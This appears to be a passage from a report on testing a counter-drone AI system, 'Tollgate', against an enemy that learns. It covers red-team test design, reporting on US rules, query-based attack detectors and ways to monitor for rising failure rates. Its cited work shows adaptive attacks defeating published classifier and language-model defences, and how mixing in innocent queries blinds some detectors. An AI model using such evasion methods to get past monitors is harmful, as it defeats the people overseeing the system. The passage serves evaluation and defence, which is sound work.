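The shortage had causes outside Ukraine. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimates that the war with Iran had reduced the American stock of Patriot interceptors by at least 65 per cent. An evaluator who entered the autumn rate into the steered-attack model would treat a supply problem as a weakness the enemy had found, and might recommend repairing the software instead of supplying more missiles.

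### Missiles in one attack are not independent trials

RUSI found that Ukraine usually stops either all the Iskanders in an attack or none. Ukraine made no interceptions in 273 of the 345 attacks with Iskanders or Kinzhals between September 2022 and 24 October 2025. From June to September 2025, when Ukraine did better, six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. Ukraine shot down all eight missiles in one of those six and 17 of 27 in another, but none in 36 of the period's 50 attacks.

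Missiles intercepted independently of one another would not produce this pattern. If each had a 37 per cent chance of interception, a single-missile attack would go without an interception 63 per cent of the time, and a larger attack less often. Even 50 single-missile attacks would therefore produce only about 31 without an interception. The real attacks averaged between three and four missiles, yet 36 of them had no interceptions.

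The missiles in an attack succeed or fail together because they face the same conditions. Whether a Patriot battery covers the target and still has interceptors affects all of them. They may also follow the same programmed path from the same direction, so anything that makes the radar misread one missile makes it misread the next.

This makes monthly rates much less certain than they look. If the 179 missiles in RUSI's summer data are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the interception rate is 30 to 45 per cent. If each of the 50 attacks is treated as one trial, the interval widens to about 24 to 51 per cent, and it should be wider still because a few large attacks contributed most of the interceptions. In October 2025, six of the 14 interceptions came on one day, when Russia fired 11 missiles. Without that day, the month's rate drops from 18 to 12 per cent.

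The interception rate on a single night can fall far below the monthly average. Kyiv Independent's *Chart of the week* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 2 of 18 ballistic missiles on the night of 12 to 13 January 2026, against a monthly average of nearly 40 per cent. An analyst with only that night's figures could have concluded that Russia had found a new weakness.

Clustering also changes how a commander should read an average interception rate. If Russia fires ten missiles and each has an independent 37 per cent chance of interception, all ten get through about 1 per cent of the time. If the defence stops either all of them or none, with the same average rate, all ten get through 63 per cent of the time. Reliability statements for a system like Tollgate should therefore include the chance of a complete failure in one raid as well as the average rate.

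### North Vietnam's SA-2 missiles

The war in Vietnam provides a longer record, with the roles reversed. North Vietnam began firing the SA-2, a Soviet surface-to-air missile, at American aircraft in 1965, and the aircrews had years to learn how to survive it. Histories of the war commonly quote these American counts:

| Year | Missiles fired | Aircraft lost | Missiles per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
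| 1965 | 194 | 11 | 18 |
| 1966 | 1,096 | 31 | 35 |
| 1967 | 3,202 | 56 | 57 |
| 1968 | 322 | 3 | 107 |
| 1972 | 4,244 | 49 | 87 |

North Vietnam claimed to have shot down many more aircraft than the Americans reported losing. By the American figures, the chance that a missile would bring down an aircraft halved within a year and fell by more than two-thirds within two.

In one well-documented case of deliberately probing a fielded weapon, the US Air Force flew a drone into the path of an SA-2 in February 1966. The drone transmitted the missile's guidance and fuse signals before the missile destroyed it, and American engineers used such recordings to build warning receivers and jammers. A single probe could teach them a lot because the drone captured the signals themselves instead of a yes-or-no result.

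But other changes also affected the yearly ratios. Specialised aircraft attacked the SA-2's radars, so missile crews switched them off or fired with less guidance. The crews also fired nearly three times as many missiles in 1967 as in 1966, perhaps at less promising targets, which would raise the ratio even if the aircrews had learned nothing. The 1968 figure is based on three losses, in a year when the United States first restricted and then stopped its bombing of the North. The record makes it plausible that a weapon's success rate can fall by half in a year against an opponent who studies it, but we can't tell from the record how much of the fall came from that study and how much from bombing.

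### The data that would isolate enemy learning

An evaluator with a defender's own records could remove the effects of supply and targeting before looking for learning. The share of missiles that a defence stops is

share stopped = share engaged × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

where *p* is the chance that one interceptor succeeds and *k* is the number fired at each missile. This assumes that the shots are independent, so it flatters a defence whose interceptors all fail for the same reason.

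In an invented campaign, the defenders at first engage 60 per cent of missiles with two interceptors each, and each interceptor has a 65 per cent chance of success (*p*). They stop 53 per cent of the missiles. Three months later they can engage only 40 per cent, with one interceptor each. The formula gives 26 per cent stopped if *p* has not changed, but the recorded figure is 16 per cent. Supply and targeting then explain 27 of the 37 percentage points lost, and *p* must have fallen from 65 to 40 per cent to explain the other 10. Only that fall in *p* could come from the enemy learning how to defeat an interceptor, and it could instead come from a new type of missile.

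To make this calculation and then test for learning, the evaluator needs, for each incoming missile:

- its type and, where wreckage or tracking reveals it, its version, path and decoys
- whether it broke down or went off course by itself
- whether a working battery with interceptors covered its target
- how many interceptors the crew fired, of which type, and whether they hit
- which attack it belonged to
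- the defence's software version and position that day
- what the enemy could have observed of the result, and when

Public sources lack most of this information. Missile Matters notes that Ukraine does not even release the number of attempted interceptions. Air forces hold much of the information in their own records, but the last item has to come from a ledger of informative probes like Tollgate's. The clearest sign of learning would be a fall in *p* that begins only after the enemy has had time to act on an observed success. The fall would affect missiles that repeat what succeeded, but not unchanged missiles that the same batteries engage in the same weeks.

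## Testing against an opponent who learns

Combat records mix the effects of enemy learning with those of empty launchers, new missiles and changed targets. On a test range, an evaluator can hold the other factors constant and let only the opponent's knowledge grow. A red team probes the system and changes its attack according to what it sees. The evaluator then plots reliability against the number of probes to get a learning curve. This curve can replace some of the guesses in the steered-attack model with measurements, especially the guess for *q*, the failure rate in a region the enemy has found.

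### How to run the test

For Tollgate, the test has five steps:

1. The testers freeze the software, the threshold and the gunners' instructions. If any of these changed halfway through, nobody could tell whether the team or the update had moved the curve.
2. A referee stands between the post and the red team and reports only what an enemy observer could have seen, which here means whether the barrel moved. The referee hides one movement in five at random, because real observers would miss some.
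3. Each team gets the 200 informative probes that the ledger allows for a 180-day campaign. Results come back in batches of about 17, as they would to an enemy with a 15-day cycle, although the team need not wait 15 real days.
4. The team plans each batch after studying the last one. It may use any drone, route or disguise that the enemy could afford.
5. At set points the team hands over its best attack. The testers fly that attack many times, record how often the post cues the gun, and tell the team nothing about the outcome.

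The last step keeps scored flights separate from probes. Suppose a team tries 40 variants of a drone five times each, and Tollgate cues on every pass. Because the referee hides some movements, about two of the 40 variants will still seem to get past on at least three of five passes. Fresh flights expose these flukes. They also correct the estimated failure rate for a real weakness, because the variant a team picks has usually done better so far than it will in the long run.

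Freezing the post matters most when its software keeps learning. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to state how often a model trains and whether it trains during the test. Testing a frozen post doesn't measure how well its owners would respond, so they may want to repair it afterwards and run a second round. That round should use the same teams, since a real enemy would also keep what it had learned.

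### Live flights, several teams and prior knowledge

A team can run thousands of simulated probes overnight, but it learns the simulator's decision boundary, which may differ from Tollgate's. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends searching a model automatically for where its output changes rapidly, then concentrating real-world tests there. It cautions that the method needs sufficiently representative models. Tollgate's testers could also play recorded rotor noise and artificial radar echoes into the real software, so that only the physics is simulated, but scored flights should always be live.

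Testing needs more than one team, because each team's search depends on luck and habit. Drone pilots may try new routes first, while signal engineers may start with the motor. The teams should not share notes, or they will soon all search the same way.

Testers also have to decide how much each team knows at the start. An enemy may have only read the sales brochure, or it may own a similar commercial sensor or have captured a post. A team can't forget what it has been told, so testers should start with the least knowledge that intelligence officers think plausible and add more later. After the ordinary test, they can give the same team a post to practise on and plot the later results as a separate curve.

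### A worked example

Five teams probe Tollgate. Each makes its first 200 probes live and another 800 against a simulator, in case the enemy sees far more than the ledger suggests. At each of four points, the testers fly every team's best attack 40 times, for 200 scored flights in all. These are the invented results:

| Probes per team | Teams with a repeatable weakness | Gun cued on the teams' best attacks | Interval if every flight is independent | Interval if each team is one trial | Reliability if 30% of attacks are steered |
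|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 199 of 200 (99.5%) | 97–100% | 69–100% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 177 of 200 (88.5%) | 83–92% | 57–100% | 96.2% |
| 200 | 3 of 5 | 127 of 200 (63.5%) | 57–70% | 43–91% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 4 of 5 | 103 of 200 (51.5%) | 45–58% | 40–83% | 85.1% |

The last column assumes, as before, that the other 70 per cent of attacks keep the testers' mix and that the post handles 99.5 per cent of those. At 200 probes the result is 0.7 × 99.5 + 0.3 × 63.5, or 88.7 per cent. The test doesn't measure the 30 per cent share, because a red team would put every drone into the weak region. Estimating how many drones the enemy could convert requires intelligence on its factories and supply lines.

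The two sets of intervals differ because all 40 flights of a team share one idea. The post misses about 60 per cent of them if the idea is good and almost none if it is bad, so the estimate depends mostly on how many teams had a good idea. One success in five teams is consistent with a true chance of about 1 to 72 per cent. Multiplying the upper end of that range by the 60 per cent miss rate gives misses on up to 43 per cent of flights, which is why the lower limit in the second row is 57 per cent. The narrower interval, 83 to 92 per cent, describes only how well the post would do against these five attacks if the testers flew them again.

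Flying each attack 80 times instead of 40 would barely change the wider interval, but using more teams would narrow it. If six teams out of ten had found a weakness within 200 probes, the interval would be about 47 to 84 per cent instead of 43 to 91.

Evaluators should also compare what the teams found. If all four successful teams found the same combination of tone and echo, one repair may undo most of the damage. Four different weaknesses would suggest that many more remain, and that a repaired post would soon fail in another way.

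### When a team finds nothing

The fifth team had identified no weakness after 1,000 probes. If one probe in 200 meets a repeatable failure, the rate assumed in the steered-attack model, a team probing at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the weakness in 1,000 probes. The fifth team probably searched badly, or it met the weakness and took it for a fluke. If the owners had hired only that team, they would have received a report listing no weaknesses in a post that four other teams could beat.

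Testers can measure a team's skill by planting weaknesses. They make copies of the software that ignore, for example, one narrow band of rotor tones, mix these with the real version, and see how many the team finds within its budget. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability that the real Tollgate has a discoverable weakness at 50 per cent. If the team finds 80 per cent of the planted weaknesses, a clean result on the real software lowers that probability to 17 per cent. If the team finds only 20 per cent, a clean result lowers it only to 44 per cent, so the owners learn little. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so testers should vary the size and shape of those they plant.

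A report of no findings should give these details instead of the word "robust". For example:

Five teams with no inside knowledge each used 200 informative probes against version 2 of the Tollgate software and found no repeatable weakness. They varied motor noise, speed, height and route, but not radar reflectors. Under the same conditions they found 8 of 10 planted weaknesses. A sixth team of similar skill could still have up to a 52 per cent chance of finding a repeatable weakness.

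The 52 per cent is the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for no successes in five teams. It is high because there were only five teams, and the number of flights they made does not affect it.

### Why a fixed list of attacks isn't enough

Counting how many attacks on a list of known ones a system withstands is cheaper than testing it against an opponent who learns. But developers can train the system on that list, and it may then resist those attacks but not slight variations of them. Zhang and colleagues' retrained radar software, for example, coped with the reflectors it had been trained on, but nobody then tested it against an attacker who could switch to larger ones.

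In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 published classifier defences they tested by designing attacks for each one. The developers had tried to use adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but had not tried hard enough. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same with 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

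Those percentages don't carry over to Tollgate, because the attackers could study how each defence worked and many of their attacks used far more attempts than a drone unit could fly. The results are better evidence that evaluators tend to stop attacking when their own system looks safe. This is a good reason to hire red teams from outside the programme and reward them for what they find.

When a red team can make only a few queries, even its choice of attack method can decide the result. A team that had 50 queries and knew RayS but not Liu and colleagues' faster attack would have failed on most pictures, and might have judged a vulnerable image classifier to be robust.

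### What official rules ask

The US rule on autonomous weapons comes close to requiring a test like this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It doesn't define "adaptive" or specify how much an adversary should learn before testers measure the weapon's success, so a programme could arguably comply by testing against a few countermeasures its own staff devised.

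Tollgate would count as semi-autonomous because it cues a gunner who decides whether to fire. It would not need the senior review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons, but its owners would still have to meet the testing standard. If a weapon that does need the review is modified, it needs a new review when the countermeasures expected against it differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Because that rule covers modified weapons, the directive doesn't clearly require another review when the enemy has learned but the weapon has stayed the same.

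The directive also focuses more on preventing strikes on the wrong target than on preventing missed targets. It requires monitoring to show when a fielded system needs more tests to ensure that it still avoids unintended engagements and resists interference. A post that had started to ignore disguised drones might not trigger that requirement.

Manual 5000.101 is more specific about method. It requires testers to try data poisoning and "extraction" as well as the evasion and interrogation tests described earlier. The Department of Defense defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, whereas security researchers often use the word for copying a model through its answers. The manual sets no number of queries and doesn't specify whether the attacker should see scores or only reactions. It gives test organisations access to training data and technical specifications,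 so a referee would have to keep these from a team playing an outsider. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

Its provision that the withheld test dataset should grow over time suits adaptive testing well, because testers could add the failures that red teams confirm. Developers need some of those examples to repair the system, so testers might release half and keep the rest to check whether the repair works on cases the developers have not seen.

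The 2025 guidebook goes further than the manual but only makes recommendations. It recommends that testers attack the system repeatedly, changing their attacks as they learn more about it, and that red teams continue after fielding. The Department of Defense gives two reasons for the later tests: complete testing beforehand is often impossible, and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It also admits that few proven techniques exist for finding such weaknesses.

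Britain's rule, JSP 936 (November 2024), implements the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI. One of these requires systems to be reliable, robust and secure, and calls for regular review of their performance limits, particularly when they are used in new contexts. A campaign in which the enemy has redesigned its drones could reasonably count as one. Like the American directive, though, the principle lets each programme decide how clever an opponent to test against.

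### The 2026 review and the test office

The American wording may already be out of date. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requiring annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. Evaluators should check for a newer text before relying on the phrase about adaptive adversaries.

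The memorandum has two competing aims. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it is meant to speed up the adoption of AI and to make sure that fielded systems are robust and controllable. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would avoid extra risk if the revision compressed testing. He worried, among other things, that a foreign adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into firing on friendly troops or civilians, leading the host country to restrict American bases.

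That would take a different kind of probing from the Tollgate example, because the enemy would be looking for harmless objects that make the system react instead of drones that it ignores. A red team should search for both, and the scored flights should include friendly aircraft and birds as well as hostile drones. A repair that makes Tollgate cue on everything doubtful would improve every figure in the table but also make this second kind of attack easier.

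The Pentagon also has fewer people to enforce its rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office, which approves the test plans of major weapons programmes, to cut its staff by about half, to 46. An office that small will struggle to judge how good a red team was, which takes more work than checking that a programme used one.

### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build the kind of red team these rules assume. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the agency's SABER programme as a 24-month effort to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions. The agency argues that nobody has a well-developed way to look for weaknesses to such attacks in systems already in use, and that attacks demonstrated in the laboratory may not work in real operations.

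According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan starts with four months of preparation. Nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles follow, in which the organisers set baselines for the attackers and defenders, then test repeatedly as the red team improves. They then do the same with drones. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the 24-month plan can't end before May 2027.

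SABER's red team will know more than most enemies. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers to bidders' questions, promises one of the red team's groups details of the vehicles from the start of the programme. The red team will also attack more than the classifier. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the surroundings. SABER should therefore help to show what a well-informed enemy could do. Its results will be less useful for estimating how long an outsider would take to learn the same things, unless the organisers also run some exercises in which the team starts with only what an outsider can observe.

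### Cost, delay and faults no enemy could use

The Tollgate test is much bigger than an ordinary one. Five teams make a total of 1,000 live probes, and the testers add 800 scored flights. If the range can handle 50 flights a day, that takes 36 flying days, compared with six for the earlier 300-flight test. At $200 a flight, the flying costs $360,000, not including the teams' pay. Repeated attacks also wear out equipment, according to the guidebook. A smaller test, with three teams making 200 probes each and 20 scored flights per team at each of three points, would need 780 flights and about 16 days. The intervals would be even wider, but the owners would at least learn whether an outsider can find a serious weakness within a realistic budget.

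Delay is the more serious objection for weapons that troops need now. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued new guidance in November 2026 meant to shorten the Pentagon's approval process for counter-drone weapons. A town with no defence gains more from a post that may decline to 85 per cent than from a better one that arrives two months later.

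But the test need not delay fielding, because the enemy also starts with no probes. If the red teams begin on the day the first posts go into service and fly five days a week, they finish in about seven weeks. By then each red team has used 200 live probes, and the enemy can act on roughly 40. The owners would probably learn of a weakness before the enemy found it, and could have a repair ready. This works only if they can update the software quickly. Directive 3000.09 helps by requiring tests to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly.

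Simulated probing may find weaknesses that no real drone can exploit. For example, a program that searches a simulator may report that Tollgate ignores anything with a tone of 7, an echo of 0.2 and a perfectly steady path, but there may be no real drone with that combination. If the owners retrain the software to catch it, they may make the post worse at recognising drones that exist. The directive's phrase "realistic and practicable" suggests a sensible filter, in which a finding counts only after the team has built the drone from parts the enemy can buy, at a price the enemy could pay in bulk, and flown it past a real post with a realistic load. Findings that fail this test belong on a list for later review, because cheaper materials or a new motor could make those drones practicable.

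The filter can also be too strict, because a red team with a small workshop and a few weeks may fail to build something that an enemy with factories could make in a few months. The guidebook lists wrong assumptions about the adversary as a limit of all adversarial testing. Evaluators can reduce this error only by asking people who study the enemy's industry to judge each discarded finding.

A red team's report is also dangerous because it explains how to carry out the best attacks on the system, so an enemy that stole it could skip the probing. Owners should restrict access to the report as tightly as access to the software's parameters, and give commanders the learning curve without the attacks used to produce it.

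## Limiting what probes reveal and noticing them

Red-team tests give a system's owners an idea of how fast an outsider can learn its weaknesses. The owners can slow that learning by showing the enemy less. They can also shorten the time it stays useful by changing the software when they notice probes or extra misses. Each of these measures has a drawback, often that more drones get through now.

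### Settings held back for war

Armed forces keep some settings and procedures, called wartime reserve modes, secret until the fighting starts. These modes help only while the enemy is unaware of them or misunderstands them. Tollgate's owners might run their posts at the usual threshold of 5 and keep a threshold of 4.5 in reserve. For a drone with an echo of 5 and a steadiness of 7, switching to the reserve threshold would move the boundary from a tone of 4.2 to 3.2. The quiet quadcopter, which scores 4.9, would then set off the gun.

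When a reserve mode is first used, what the enemy has already learned becomes partly out of date. The protection starts to run out that day, because the enemy begins to observe the new mode. If the enemy takes 15 days to act on what it sees, the owners can count on about two weeks of protection, so they should save the mode for a large raid. If the new mode is only a small change, the enemy also has less to learn, because it already knows that noise matters and only has to search a short stretch below 4.2.

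Keeping the 4.5 setting secret makes it harder to use and to test. More birds will set off alerts at that setting, and gunners who have never worked with it may start to ignore the alerts. Testers can't use it where outsiders might watch, so they get fewer trials. If they complete 30 flights at a closed range without a miss, the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the 300 open flights.

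The enemy may also work out the reserve mode in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an instruction on updating jammers and warning receivers, assigned an intelligence centre to predict the reserve modes of foreign systems. A captured post could also reveal it, unless the owners load the mode only when they need it.

Keeping a whole model in reserve reduces performance more than keeping a threshold in reserve. Zhang and colleagues split their training data among three models so that two could be held back. Under an outsider's attack, each was right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

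### Emissions and visible reactions

Turning off a radar hides a post's position, but it can also create a new reaction for the enemy to observe. If Tollgate's radar came on only when the microphones heard a rotor, anyone with a receiver would know what the microphones had heard. A fixed or random schedule avoids this. While the radar is off, however, the software has no echo to add to the score. A quadcopter with a tone of 7 then drops from 6.4 to 4.9 and gets through. Radio messages pose a similar problem, and posts can send dummy messages to keep their traffic steady if they have the capacity to spare. (An adaptive radar can also mask its priorities, with some loss of tracking.)

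Tollgate's barrel gives away the most. With the same rates as before for turning, firing and hitting (90 per cent, 60 per cent and one in three), an enemy that starts with even odds and sees nothing happen on several independent passes becomes 95 per cent confident that the post ignores its drone after this many:

| What the enemy can observe | Passes without a reaction, if the post recognises the drone | Passes needed |
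|---|---|---|
| The barrel | 10% | 2 |
| Gunfire only | 46% | 4 |
| Gunfire only, with the gunner firing half as often | 73% | 10 |
| Only whether the drone survives | 82% | 15 |

A screen around the gun moves the enemy from the first row to the second, and has little downside if it doesn't block the gunner's view. Holding fire does much more harm, because if the gunner fires half as often, the post brings down 9 recognised drones in every 100 instead of 18. Gunners could hold fire only on drones they take for probes, but some of those will carry explosives. Holding fire makes most sense as a trap, in which the enemy buys one type of drone in bulk because it seemed to get through, and the gunners then start firing at it.

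The owners could also swing the barrel at random. If it swung on 45 per cent of passes by drones the post ignores, one pass would give the enemy about 0.18 bits of information instead of 0.76. This mainly weakens the evidence from seeing a swing. A pass without a swing would still leave the enemy 85 per cent confident that the post ignores its drone, down from 91 per cent. Random swings also wear out the mount and can leave the gun pointing the wrong way when a real target arrives.

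Laboratory defences that disguise a model's answers mostly alter its confidence scores. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested one that misleads attackers about whether a change to an image has helped. The protected classifier was right on 61.7 per cent of attacked images, but only 41.5 per cent once the attacker adapted. They designed a replacement that held up better. They also point out that such a defence does not affect an attacker who sees only decisions, because the decisions stay the same. Tollgate's enemy never sees a score, so Tollgate's owners have to disguise its reaction instead.

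Delaying a reaction can make it harder to see or attribute. A gunner might wait until a drone has passed behind a wood that hides the post from the road. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second and the post detects it at 1,500 metres, the gunner has 75 seconds before it arrives, and waiting 25 seconds uses a third of that time.

Owners can use the ledger to choose which channel to close first. In towns, banning all published footage would only reduce the 144 informative probes to about 132, because footage shows few reactions that the enemy can't see in other ways. Jamming every video link would reduce them to about 80, though jammers can disrupt friendly radios and reveal the post's location.

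### Recognising a run of probes

Companies that let the public query their models face a similar problem, and researchers have built detectors that look for attacks in the sequence of queries. Most rely on the fact that an attacker submits many versions of the same image. Blacklight, an older detector, fingerprints parts of each image and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints match earlier ones. Stills from a fixed camera also match each other, so they can trigger false alarms.

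Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second check in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Once their detector has collected at least 15 similar queries, it applies a statistical test to the model's confidence scores in the order they arrived. Scores for camera stills vary with no pattern over time, but an attacker chooses each query based on the model's last answer, so the scores for an attacker's queries tend to depend on earlier ones.

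They hid the first 50 queries of an attack among about 7,000 innocent images, including 2,000 camera stills. Across five kinds of attack, the detector caught 98 to 100 per cent of the attack queries. On ImageNet photographs, an average of 6 per cent of the queries it flagged were innocent, compared with 42 per cent for Blacklight at its standard settings. It needed an average of about 20 queries to identify an attack on small pictures and 45 on ImageNet photographs.

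Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. Suppose an attacker adds random steps r₁, r₂ and r₃ to the same image. The two successive changes are r₂ − r₁ and r₃ − r₂. In thousands of dimensions, random steps of equal length are almost at right angles to each other, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is close to

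−1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5

Ordinary images give a much wider spread of cosines. The detector examines the last 256 cosines, and it detected six kinds of attack at more than 99 per cent of the points where Park and colleagues checked. It gave false alarms on 1.3 per cent of infrared images taken from aircraft, compared with 17 per cent for Blacklight. On nearly identical film frames, its false-alarm rate was 18 per cent. Detection fell to about 80 per cent when two ordinary queries accompanied each attack query, and failed completely when there were ten. A filter that first removed unrelated images restored detection to above 99 per cent.

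Adaptive attackers have defeated several detectors. Newer designs such as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which links each query to the most similar earlier ones, are meant to withstand such attackers.

Field probes give a detector far less evidence. An enemy that picks an isolated post and arranges for someone to watch needs about 13 flights to get seven informative probes, enough to find Tollgate's minimum speed if it reads every reaction correctly. By then, Lee and colleagues' detector would not have received the 15 queries it needs. Wind and range change the measurements from one flight to the next, which hides any regular pattern in the steps. Drones of the same model sound alike, so similarity between flights is no more a sign of probing than similarity between camera stills. Ordinary attacks arrive between the probes, and there is no equivalent of a user account to link one flight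 to the next.

The owners have the advantage of seeing the scores. They could log the score of every object at all 40 posts, including those the posts ignore, and count the drones that come close to the threshold. Suppose one drone in ten normally scores within half a point of it. In a typical week of 78 drones, about eight would score that close. The count would reach 15 or more in just under one week in a hundred, so 15 is a reasonable alarm level. If 12 of the week's 78 drones were deliberate probes near the boundary, the alarm would go off 97 per cent of the time. With only three probes, it would go off 7 per cent of the time, so a patient enemy would probably escape notice for months.

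Such an alarm may also come late. An older detector looks for users whose queries leave the model nearly undecided between two classes, but Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who has got that far is probably close to success. Tollgate's owners should treat an alarm as a reason to test the part of the boundary being probed at once.

### Noticing that more drones get through

If the probing goes unnoticed, the owners can still watch for its result. A weekly miss count works for a large, sudden change, but a cumulative-sum chart also picks up a moderate one by adding up the evidence from every engagement. Suppose a post normally fails in 5 per cent of engagements, and its owners want to know quickly if that rises to 20 per cent. They keep a running total that starts at zero:

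- After a failure, they add ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39.
- After a success, they add ln(0.80/0.95), which is −0.17.
- If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero.
- If it reaches ln 1000, or 6.91, they raise the alarm.

The alarm is raised when the running total reaches 6.91. Each failure adds 1.39 and each success subtracts 0.17, so five failures in a row are just enough. While the failure rate stays at 5 per cent, false alarms come at least 1,000 engagements apart on average. Once the rate has risen to 20 per cent, the total grows by an average of 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17, or 0.14, per engagement, so detection takes about 6.91/0.14, or 50 engagements.

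A chart detects a large rise in the failure rate sooner than a small one. A chart designed to detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would need about 330 engagements. Tollgate's failure rate would rise from 0.5 to 18.3 per cent if the enemy found the region in the steered-attack model, and a suitable chart would need only about 15 encounters to detect that. The 40 posts together meet about 11 drones a day, so the alarm would come within two days if somebody found and reported every miss. A single post meets only 50 drones in the whole 180-day campaign, so posts that run the same software should share a chart.

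These figures assume independent engagements. Suppose the drones arrive in raids of five, and the post either stops all five or misses all five. A single missed raid is enough to trigger an alarm. At the normal failure rate, the post misses one raid in 20, so false alarms come about every 100 engagements instead of every 1,000 or more. The owners can prevent this by entering each raid as a single result, but detection then takes about 50 raids, or 250 engagements. Outcomes within real raids will usually be only partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.25 within raids of five, the design effect is 2, and a chart adjusted for it would need roughly 100 engagements for detection.

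Separate charts for each type of drone help when the enemy exploits a weakness in the post's defence against only one type. Suppose quiet quadcopters make up a tenth of the traffic and the post's failure rate against them jumps from 5 to 60 per cent. The overall failure rate rises only to 10.5 per cent, so a chart for all drones, designed to detect a rate of 20 per cent, could take several hundred encounters to raise an alarm. A chart for quiet quadcopters alone would raise one after about ten encounters with them, or about 100 encounters with drones of all types. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so the owners still have to rule out bad weather, a broken microphone or an empty gun.

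### Moving the boundary

A software change can make what the enemy has learned useless, if it comes soon enough. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with the radar war between the Allied and Axis powers in World War II, when it mattered how fast each side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued another. They say a fix for an AI system takes days or weeks to develop and hours to distribute, and training people in any new procedure adds weeks.

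At Tollgate, noticing the problem might take two days, developing a fix 14 and flying 300 test flights six, which makes 22 days before the update goes out. If the gunners need two weeks of training first, the total is 36. An enemy that searches for a threshold in batches needs about 30 days. With a captured post, it needs about 17, mostly spent waiting for the results of two confirming probes. If the enemy finds a new and equally bad weakness after every repair, reliability averages out over the cycle as follows:

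| Enemy's learning time | Time to repair | Share of time exploited | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 days | 42% | 92.0% |
| 30 days | 36 days | 55% | 89.8% |
| 17 days | 22 days | 56% | 89.5% |
| 17 days | 36 days | 68% | 87.4% |

The table is pessimistic for a system with few weaknesses, because the enemy will take longer to find each new one. It also shows why the owners should prefer fixes that leave the gunners' work unchanged. They could change the threshold every 30 days without waiting for an alarm, so that the result of a planned search would be out of date as soon as the search finished. Running different settings at different posts, or several classifiers in random order, also makes the boundary harder to find.

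Tollgate's owners should measure their own repair time instead of using RAND's estimates. The 1994 U.S. Air Force instruction required a worldwide exercise every year under simulated wartime conditions, in which participants recorded the time between the critical steps of an update. Units also practised sending the data every quarter. Commands had to give flight tests of new software a higher priority in wartime. Doing the same would help at Tollgate, where test flights take six of the 22 days.

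The 300 clean flights tested version 2 of the software, so they don't automatically justify skipping those flights for the new version. How much of that evidence still counts depends on the change. If the owners only lower the threshold from 5 to 4.5, every drone that scored above 5 still sets off the gun, so the successes still count. The false-alarm tests don't cover the new threshold, because nobody has checked how gunners cope with birds that score between 4.5 and 5.

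Retraining the model, by contrast, can change its decisions anywhere, including on drones that the old version handled well. Testers can replay recordings of the 300 flights through the new version within hours, which will catch obvious errors. But the developers may have trained the model on the same recordings, so a replay with no misses doesn't count as 300 fresh trials. If testers have time for only 60 new flights and see no misses, those flights support a reliability of 95 per cent, not 99, even if the new version is better.

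More drastic changes undo more of what the enemy has learned but can also reduce accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image before classification, in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.
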